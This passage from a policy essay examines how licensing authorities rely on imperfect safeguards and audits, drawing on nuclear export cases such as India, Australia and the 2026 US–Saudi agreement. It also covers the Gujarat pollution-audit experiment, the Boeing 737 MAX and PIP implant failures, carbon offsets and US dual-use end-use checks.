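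On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the NSG exempted India from the requirement. India had pledged to separate its civilian and military plants, put the civilian ones under safeguards, adopt an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters argued that India would keep its weapons whatever the suppliers did, so it was better to have 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection than only a few. The United States also wanted closer relations with India and hoped to sell it reactors.

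Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that held out for stricter terms. Critics objected that the exemption rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT and would not end automatically if India tested another weapon. They also argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs.

Suppose a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 450, leaving 50 tonnes for weapons. If it imports 300 tonnes for the power stations, it can spare 350 tonnes of its own. Inspectors could follow every kilogram of the imports and correctly conclude that none of it went into a weapon, even though the imports had made more weapons possible. The extra uranium is useful only if the country has military plants that can process it, but India kept eight power reactors outside safeguards as well as its dedicated military reactors.

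The weakness was therefore irrelevant to whether India would misuse the imported fuel, but highly relevant to whether the trade would help India build bombs. Better inspections of the imports would not have changed this.

India put the 14 reactors under safeguards. Its Additional Protocol came into force in 2014, but critics consider it a weak version of the model text, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). India has since bought uranium from several countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada. No American company has sold India a reactor, so American industry gained less than it hoped.

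### Australia's conditions on uranium

Australia exports uranium only to countries that have signed a peaceful-use agreement with it. A parliamentary committee reviews each agreement before ratification, but the government can ignore the committee's advice.

In September 2008 the committee reported on an agreement with Russia. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia offers the IAEA a list of plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect, if any. The committee heard that the IAEA had not inspected any since 2001. The committee advised the government not to ratify the agreement until Russia had separated its civilian and military plants, and said that inspectors should visit any site that would handle Australian uranium.

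Australian officials replied that the IAEA had little reason to send its few inspectors to a country that already had nuclear weapons. The officials relied instead on Russia's promises and on the records it would have to keep of Australian nuclear material. The Australian government ratified the agreement without waiting for the inspections, and it came into force in November 2010.

The missing inspections mattered because Australia's policy was that its uranium must never be used in weapons, even though the officials were right that Russia had no need to steal Australian uranium to make weapons. The Russian accounts were also weak evidence, since they came from the party that Australia wanted to check. Trade was small until September 2014, when Australia suspended uranium sales to Russia because of its actions in Ukraine, not because of safeguards.

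The committee examined a similar agreement with India in 2015. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, warned that the agreement might not let Australia track its uranium inside India. The committee supported ratification but wanted no uranium sold until the IAEA had verified that India's civilian and military plants were fully separate and India had set up an independent nuclear regulator by law. It also wanted better safety inspections at Indian plants.

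These conditions had no deadline and needed none, because Australia would have kept the uranium until India met them. The government declined to delay exports and brought the agreement into force in November 2015. The next year, parliament passed a law to protect approved sales to India from legal challenges based on Australia's treaty commitments on safeguards. Australia sent a small sample for testing in 2017, but regular trade did not begin in the next few years. Because Australia had already agreed to sell, the prospect of buying its uranium gave India little reason to hurry its reforms.

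### Requiring the Additional Protocol

Suppliers can also require the customer to let inspectors look for undeclared activity. Since George W. Bush's presidency, the United States has asked its nuclear partners to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access for this purpose (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). In 2011 the NSG made the protocol a condition for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce the material for a bomb. Limiting the condition to this technology is sensible, because a hidden plant is a greater worry if the customer has recently learned how to build one.

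The NSG's rule had to accommodate two of the group's own members, Argentina and Brazil, which had not adopted the protocol. The group makes decisions by consensus, so either could have blocked the rule. The rule therefore allows a supplier to accept other suitable safeguards "pending" adoption of the protocol, including a regional system of accounting and control approved by the IAEA's Board. Argentina and Brazil have such a system, in which a joint agency sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

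Former rivals have good reason to check each other carefully, but the joint agency mainly verifies material that the two governments have declared, so it adds less evidence about hidden plants. The exception's wording also implies that it is temporary, yet the NSG set no end date. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States has kept encouraging both countries to adopt the protocol. By Menton's count, they are still the only American nuclear partners that have not committed to doing so, fifteen years after the rule.

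American law does not make the Additional Protocol a condition of export. The licensing criteria in the U.S. Code require the safeguards that the NPT calls for, which a country can have without the protocol. In 2024 Congress added only a duty to report some exports. Under the U.S. Code's *Export licensing procedures*, the NRC must now notify five congressional committees when it licenses certain items for a country that lacks the protocol or has not joined the 2005 amendment to the main treaty on guarding nuclear material.

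The rule covers three kinds of item:

- fresh fuel containing plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium, except uranium enriched to less than 20%
- reactors that use such fuel
- equipment for reprocessing used fuel or for separating plutonium or uranium-233.

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, so the NRC can license one for a country that lacks the protocol without having to notify the committees. Enrichment equipment is not on the list either, though the worries about Iran centered on an enrichment plant.

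The NRC sends the notice after it has issued the licence, and the committees cannot vote on it. Congress passed the rule as part of a law meant to speed up the use of advanced reactors and support exports, which may explain why Congress did not add another obstacle to exports. Critics who consider the protocol necessary would want the NRC to refuse these exports, or at least to tell Congress before approving them. An older rule from 1998, on exports to non-NATO countries that have tested a nuclear weapon, requires a more detailed notice, with delivery dates, the exporter's name and the customer's recent conduct.

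### The Saudi agreement

The United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. American companies need such an agreement before they can export reactors or fuel. It is called a 123 agreement, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Saudi Arabia has no power reactor yet. It has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, but its crown prince told Fox News in 2023 that if Iran got a nuclear weapon, "we have to get one", as ThePrint reported.

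Talks had lasted more than a decade, partly because Saudi Arabia would not adopt the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands. In November 2025 it told Congress that it would not require the protocol, a decision that a 2020 law obliges the president to justify in a report.

Under a separate bilateral safeguards agreement, the IAEA would carry out extra inspections at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. According to the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, inspectors could take environmental samples and enter a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building used for the cooperation and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel programme. Declared nuclear material elsewhere in the country would remain under ordinary IAEA safeguards.

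The extra inspections would not cover the whole Saudi programme. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), they would apparently exclude uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia carried out alone, and future plants built without American involvement. The bilateral agreement also does not seem to give inspectors the protocol's right to visit undeclared places. If a visit to a covered site left a question open, the two governments would consult the IAEA about how to resolve it.

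The agreement also leaves open whether Saudi Arabia will enrich uranium. The two countries would first spend two years studying whether enrichment makes commercial sense. If they then agreed to use American technology, the enrichment limit would be 5%, or up to 20% after a further study. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the first study did not support an American-built plant. A plant built that way would probably not be a covered site.

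### The arguments over Saudi Arabia

The administration mainly argues that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China or Russia, which ask for fewer assurances. The deal would give American industry tens of billions of dollars of work and Washington some influence over the programme. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", according to AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026).

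Kratzer argued similarly in 1982 that a customer refused by the United States could buy elsewhere. The argument is persuasive for reactors, which China and Russia are eager to sell, but weaker for enrichment, because neither has shown much interest in exporting that technology, as Menton notes. Both also belong to the NSG, so they are supposed to follow its 2011 rule.

Wright also seemed to claim that only two American partners had adopted the Additional Protocol. Menton points out that only two have *not* adopted it, and suggests that Wright confused the protocol with the "gold standard", under which a customer also gives up enrichment and reprocessing. Only Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates meet that standard. Supporters can fairly argue that the gold standard is unusual, but so is an agreement without the protocol.

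The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). His opinion deserves weight on whether his inspectors can do the work. But the terms would give him access that Saudi Arabia's existing agreement does not require, so he has good reason to welcome them even if that access is too narrow for a supplier's purposes.

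Senator John Cornyn went further and said that, with IAEA monitoring, "we would know if there were anything different going on". That would be reasonable to expect at a covered site but not across the whole country. In the earlier example of a customer that might have a hidden plant, good inspections of declared material still left a risk of about 3.3%. If the Additional Protocol gave inspectors even a 50% chance of finding that plant, a clean report would reduce the risk to about 1.8%. The 50% is a guess, but the extra visits to covered sites would mostly reduce the part of the risk that was already small.

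The missing protocol therefore matters a great deal for a decision about enrichment. It matters less for the first reactor, because inspectors can count its fuel and no one may reprocess it without US consent. The two countries could have limited the effect of this weakness by cooperating on reactors now and putting off enrichment until Saudi Arabia adopted the protocol. The agreement delays any decision on enrichment but does not make that decision depend on the protocol.

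American intelligence might detect a hidden plant, and American companies working in the country might hear about one. But Congress has no public estimate of how likely either is. Saudi Arabia also has not promised to adopt the protocol later, so Congress cannot count on the deficiency being fixed.

Some critics want Congress to reject the agreement, while others would accept it with tighter terms. Senator Edward Markey called it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race", according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. He and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October. The Arms Control Association suggested that Congress could let the agreement stand but block exports under it until Saudi Arabia adopts the protocol. Congress set a precedent in the agreement with China, when it made licences depend on a certification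 that China was meeting non-proliferation conditions.

As of 4 December 2026, the Senate had still not voted. The review period was due to end in mid-December, and the agreement could then take effect unless both chambers had voted against it. President Trump could veto a resolution of disapproval, and overriding the veto would require a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, so they may still try to restrict US exports.

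After the review ends, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters, and the IAEA's Board must approve the bilateral safeguards agreement before any cooperation starts. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, though the text contains no such condition.

### Open waivers and silent ones

The five tests give different results in these cases:

| Decision | Relevance | Confinement | Other evidence | Repair |
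|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG exemption for India | High, if imports free local uranium for bombs | Poor, because local uranium can go to military plants | Intelligence, of unknown strength | Only for civilian plants |
| Australian uranium for Russia | High for Australia's promise, low for Russia's arsenal | Possible, by site | Russia's own accounts | None required before sale |
| Australian uranium for India | As for the NSG exemption | Possible, if Australia could track its uranium | India's accounts and IAEA inspections of civilian plants | Committee's conditions rejected |
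| NSG exception for Argentina and Brazil | High for enrichment technology | Good, by type of technology | Joint inspections, mostly of declared material | Expected, but no date |
| US notice rule of 2024 | Varies with the export | By item, but omits enrichment | Left to the ordinary licence review | None |
| US–Saudi agreement | High for enrichment, lower for a first reactor | Possible, but the agreement does not do it | Intelligence and commercial contacts | None promised |

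The table has no column for whether the deficiency was identified because the answer would be yes in every row. Anyone can look up which countries lack an Additional Protocol or keep plants outside safeguards. It is much harder to find out where cameras keep failing or a government keeps rejecting inspectors. Legislators therefore tend to debate gaps in a country's agreements, and may never vote on a country that has all the agreements but is poorly inspected.

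A government waives a requirement openly if it says what is missing, explains why it is going ahead, and gives others a chance to object. The Indian exemption was open in this sense. Under American law, both chambers of Congress must also approve any agreement with a country that lacks full-scope safeguards, and Congress approved the Indian agreement by recorded vote in October 2008.

The administration openly told Congress that it had dropped the protocol from the Saudi agreement. The Atomic Energy Act does not require the protocol, so the agreement can take effect if Congress does nothing. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's public assessment does not discuss how the deal fits with the NSG's 2011 rule. Officials could argue that the bilateral agreement, once the IAEA's Board approves it, is one of the other suitable safeguards that the rule allows. But the NSG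 wrote that exception for countries that were expected to adopt the protocol eventually.

Two side letters to the agreement are classified, and the administration has refused requests from senators of both parties to release them. Merkley, who has read them, says there is no reason for the secrecy. The letters may contain the terms for an enrichment plant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the administration has addressed the weakest part of the deal.

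The drawback of disclosing a waiver is that other customers can ask for the same treatment. The United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment in 2009 but can reopen its agreement with the United States if a neighbour gets better terms. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other countries do not face, so American negotiators may find it harder to demand that Iran accept the Additional Protocol after excusing Saudi Arabia from it.

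## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A licensing authority can allow for deficiencies in an audit only if it knows about them, and it usually has to learn about them from the auditor. The IAEA criticised its own inspections in writing, but a private auditor whose client can replace it has less reason to be so frank.

The detection probability in the earlier calculations is therefore the chance that the auditor finds a violation multiplied by the chance that it then reports it. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of violations but reports only a third of those. The effective detection probability is 30%, so a clean report lowers a 5% chance of a violation to about 3.7%, instead of the 0.55% it would be if the auditor reported everything it found. The authority cannot tell from the reports whether an auditor withholds violations, so somebody has to repeat some of the work.

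### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists ran a large two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, certain factories in Gujarat had been required to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings.

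The scheme had many safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A factory that filed no audit risked closure.

Hardly anybody thought the audits were reliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The regulator reviewed most reports only cursorily. Manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished because nobody followed them up, but they lost.

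The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
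3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of the plants that were under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know that anyone would check their figures.

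### What the repeat measurements found

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of their readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit, and that 73% of all readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

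A clean report of this kind was almost worthless. Out of 100 readings, auditors flagged 7 as over the limit and passed 93, but about 59 were over it. Even if all 7 flagged readings were violations, about 52 of the 93 that passed were too. A clean report therefore lowered the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass when the researchers had assigned it than when the factory had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still put 39% of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

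Factories under the new rules also polluted less. When the researchers measured both groups again about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in these factories than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in wastewater and came from the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings in the comparison group shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

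The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of those against plants less than 50% over. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. As with Hendrie's difficulty in 1979, an accurate report changes behaviour only if the authority is prepared to act on it.

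Duflo and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder, also includes preliminary results from a parallel trial. In that trial, recently retired officials roughly doubled the government's own inspections, from two to four a year per plant. The regulator cited more of these plants for violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for better audits, and the difference is too small to show that better audits work better than extra inspections.

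### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them together. They argued that each part needed the others. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can keep the money without changing how they audit. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks a few readings.

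There are two clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old rules reported more accurately when a college had recently checked one of their clients. Factories still paid these auditors, so the prospect of being caught seems to have had some effect by itself.

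Back-checks are much better at catching an auditor who lies often than one who lies once. If colleges recheck 20% of visits at random and always spot a false reading, an auditor who lies once has an 80% chance of escaping, while one who lies on ten visits has about an 11% chance. Missing a single lie may be tolerable for factory wastewater, where the regulator cares about the total. A licensing authority that worries about one disastrous export would have to recheck nearly every audit of exports that could be disastrous.

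Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. They included random allocation of auditors, set fees and rechecks by academic experts. Factories pay a fixed price and software picks the auditor, so neither side has any discretion, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people rechecking audits might eventually collude with auditors.

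India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require random assignment and bar auditors with a financial interest in the project. They leave fees to later guidelines. The agency that supervises auditors must monitor their performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating a set share of their measurements. The rules also mention audits that the project's owner assigns, which appears to conflict with random assignment. If government officials and an auditor disagree, the officials' report prevails.

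### Boeing's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. Under a programme set up by Congress, it delegates some of this work to the manufacturer, whose employees check the design on the FAA's behalf. This is weaker than a third-party audit because the employees are checking their colleagues' work and may lose their jobs for reporting bad news, whereas an outside auditor may lose a client. The advantage of delegation is that these employees know the aircraft far better than an outsider could.

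Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty "to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. The FAA therefore examined the system less closely than it might have. By delegating review work, it had also let Boeing influence which parts of the aircraft it examined.

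Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew of problems but did not report them to the agency. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the FAA did not hear of them and the design did not change enough. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault of this kind in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume four. The investigators called Boeing's silence inexcusable but acknowledged that the company did not have to share the result with the FAA.

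The final report, written by staff of the Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The head of the FAA had told the committee that the certification system was not broken but could improve. But the aircraft had met the rules, and the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, thought that was the problem: "it was compliant and not safe".

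In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the FAA more say over which of their employees act on its behalf. The FAA still delegates work to these employees.

### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify high-risk medical devices. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, for its silicone breast implants. TÜV's job was to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design and carry out checks after the implants were on sale, according to the National Law Review.

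TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine the implants or PIP's business records. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone, which did not meet the quality standards. PIP became insolvent, so patients sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

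The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's records. It had to act only if it received evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports. This duty is rather circular, because an auditor who does not check the records is unlikely to find the evidence that would require it to do so.

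A certificate should protect patients against dishonest manufacturers, so PIP's deception does not fully excuse TÜV, though its supporters could fairly say that no auditor can check everything. An announced visit mostly tests whether the company can look compliant for a day.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices. These requirements corrected the fault that let PIP's fraud continue, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays its auditor.

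### An inspectorate that its members fund

The IAEA's position is closer to that of the assigned auditors in Gujarat. Its member states fund it through a common budget, and a state's contribution does not depend on what inspectors conclude about it. A state that has joined the NPT cannot choose a more lenient inspectorate.

The states that the IAEA inspects also approve its budget, sit on its Board and can reject individual inspectors. No single state can buy a clean report, but they all have an interest in inspections that are cheap and not too intrusive. This collective pressure fits the 1981 complaints about staff shortages and timid senior officials better than bribery would.

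The IAEA also has no equivalent of the back-checks, because no second team goes to the same ponds a fortnight later to measure the same fuel. Foreign intelligence can sometimes contradict the inspectors' findings, but it rarely tests whether they missed something they could have seen during an inspection.

A cheaper test is possible in principle. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. A supervisor could, with an operator's cooperation, replace a fuel assembly with a dummy before a routine inspection. A few dozen trials would give the licensing authority a rough estimate of the probability of detection, which Gilinsky never had. But the estimate would be of little use for judging whether inspectors would catch a state that was actively trying to deceive them.

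### Can applicant-paid audits work?

Companies almost everywhere hire and pay their own financial auditors, and investors still find the accounts useful. Defenders of this arrangement argue that who pays matters less if the state licenses auditors, courts hold them liable for negligence, and someone regularly rechecks their work.

Gujarat is a partial test of this argument. Its auditors needed a certificate, had to change clients after three years and could be struck off, yet most of their soot and dust readings were implausible. But the regulator hardly used the reports, and nobody systematically rechecked them. The experiment therefore shows that weakly enforced licensing is not enough, but it doesn't rule out that strict enforcement would work. Client-paid auditors improved after a back-check, which is slight evidence that strict enforcement might help.

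Credit ratings show a similar bias among large, well-known firms. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Carbon offsets are a less settled case. A developer runs a project meant to reduce emissions and sells credits to companies that want to compensate for their own emissions. The developer hires an auditor from a list approved by the registry, which issues the credits. Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that this system cannot guarantee that credits reflect real reductions, and that more than 80% of them might not. They examined 95 projects that had claimed too many credits. According to Drilled, 21 of the 33 approved auditors had helped audit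 those projects.

*Beyond the Headlines*, a reply from Verra, the largest registry, objects that the researchers picked projects they already knew to be overstated, out of 2,485 that Verra had registered. This is a sound objection to using the 95 projects to estimate how often audits fail, but it does not explain why so many approved auditors let them through. The registry is also an awkward choice to supervise auditors, because it too benefits when projects issue more credits.

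Carbon audits are harder to recheck than chimney readings in Gujarat, where two colleges can measure the same chimney and compare numbers. Giles told Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that she had counted over 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit. Two auditors can honestly disagree about how much forest a landowner would otherwise have cut down, so a bias towards the client can pass for an honest difference in judgement. Some of that bias may be unconscious, in which case the threat of being struck off would do less to remove it.

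South Korea offers better evidence on the effect of choice alone, because its financial auditors already work under professional regulation. Under a reform that began in 2019, a listed company chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim found that these appointments were associated with better financial reporting, measured by how much companies smoothed their earnings from year to year. A study of an older Korean rule, *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that companies with appointed auditors made less use of accounting adjustments that depend on managers' discretion.

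But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구* (2025), which followed listed companies from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed the auditor. It improved only where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. This gives some support to companies that say the benefit comes from replacing a familiar auditor, whoever picks the new one. An appointed auditor also has to learn the client's books from scratch. In a survey reported in Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*, companies complained about high fees and intense audits, though an intense audit is not obviously a fault.

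The Korean results suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the client helps less where auditors are already under real supervision. In Gujarat, where supervision was weak, a package of changes that included this one made a very large difference. A licensing authority that cannot recheck an auditor's work therefore has more reason to choose the auditor itself.

Liability is the least dependable of the three safeguards. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to PIP's victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the EU court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients but left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil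 court then dismissed Schmitt's claim, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

An auditor who expects to wait that long for an uncertain judgment may worry more about keeping the client next year. The threat is also limited, because a firm cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. Those might cover the harm from a batch of faulty implants, but no audit firm could compensate a city attacked with a nuclear weapon made from fuel the firm had certified.

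## Dual-use exports: checks after delivery and withdrawal of permission

Suing an auditor can take more than a decade, as PIP's patients found, and it does not recover technology the customer should never have received. A licensing authority can accept a weaker audit if it can notice a mistake soon after delivery and limit the harm. The United States tries to do this with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. American officials visit some customers after delivery, and the government can withdraw permission from customers it no longer trusts.

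### From the licence to the end-use check

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods. An exporter that needs a licence tells BIS what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose. Much of this information comes from the buyer, which may have to sign an end-use statement about how it will use the goods. BIS therefore relies on a promise at first, as the NRC does with reactor fuel.

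BIS tests some of these promises with end-use checks. A pre-licence check establishes before shipment whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification is a visit to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as intended. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps:

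1. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky exports.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government or company and arranges a visit through the American embassy.
3. An export control officer inspects the goods and collects evidence.
4. The analyst records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor decides.
5. If the result is bad, the analyst adds the company to a watch list, so that its future licence applications get closer scrutiny, and may open an investigation.

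The rating is "favourable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" if there are signs that it is not, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check. An unverified rating is equivalent to an accountant's disclaimer.

Even a favourable rating only describes what the officer saw that day. The buyer can move a machine the following week, and counting the chips in a data centre does not show the officer who is using them over the internet.

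In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers abroad to do most of these checks. Other officials sometimes do them instead. In a report on firearms exports, GAO warned that trade-promotion staff might introduce American exporters to a foreign distributor and later have to check that same distributor.

### How many checks BIS makes

BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in those two years. Of these, 676 mainly concerned Russia and Belarus, often because a company in another country might forward the goods there. Officials rated 544 of the 676 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

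BIS argued that its checks were effective, since almost 20% of them ended in one of the two bad ratings. That rate suggests that the analysts were choosing suspicious cases, but it doesn't measure how many violations they missed. If one check in five was still finding a problem, more checks would probably have found more violations. The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many checks would be enough. BIS refused because it thought a target would encourage officers to rush.

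The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

Checks in China are rare compared with the volume of trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS had called this kind of comparison misleading, because most American exports are harmless or outside its jurisdiction. The objection is fair, and the share of risky exports that BIS checks must be higher, but neither audit estimates it.

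The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's records. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, although analysts are supposed to submit results within five or ten days. Because of these delays, analysts had not put Chinese companies on the watch list after 13 bad results. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors.

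Follow-up was also slow in the Russia cases. After one unverified check, analysts took 706 days to put the company on the watch list, and in 15 of the 94 unverified cases they had not listed the company. BIS opened 290 investigations related to Russia or Belarus during the period and had closed only seven, too few for the auditors to assess how BIS handled violations. Such investigations generally take four to five years.

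An end-use check is therefore more useful for deciding on the customer's next licence than for correcting the last one, though it helps only if officials use the result. GAO's *Export Controls*, which examined checks from fiscal years 2000 to 2002, found that a company with an unfavourable check could still get a licence.

### When a government blocks the visit

BIS officers also depend on the host government to let them in to carry out checks. A former American official told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's Ministry of Commerce had routinely "constrained" these checks, sometimes by allowing officers only half a day. GAO had reported in its earlier study that China limited access.

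On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines for host governments to allow its checks. According to the trade newsletter WTTL (2022), if a government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS would add the company to its Unverified List. If the government still failed to cooperate, BIS would begin a further 60-day process to add the company to the Entity List.

Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to send goods to a company on the Unverified List. If the goods don't need a licence, the company must sign a statement for the exporter before receiving them. The Entity List is more restrictive, because exporters need a licence to send a listed company any item specified in its entry.

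In the accompanying rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies. It removed nine others after verifying that they were legitimate. For those already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

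The policy reverses the presumption of adequacy. BIS does not need evidence of misuse, and a listed company has to show that it is reliable. This can be unfair to an honest company whose government refuses the visit, and BIS acknowledged in the rule that the risk might come from the government's actions rather than the company's. But a government that blocks checks now risks cutting off its companies' supplies, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

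There is some evidence that the policy worked. About two months later, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, described a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). The inspector general reported 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in 2023. However, China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

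BIS was less strict in the Russia cases. It added companies to the Unverified List after only 8 of the 94 unverified checks. Listing was not compulsory, but in 19 cases analysts told the auditors that they should have nominated the company for listing but had not.

### Approving a customer in advance

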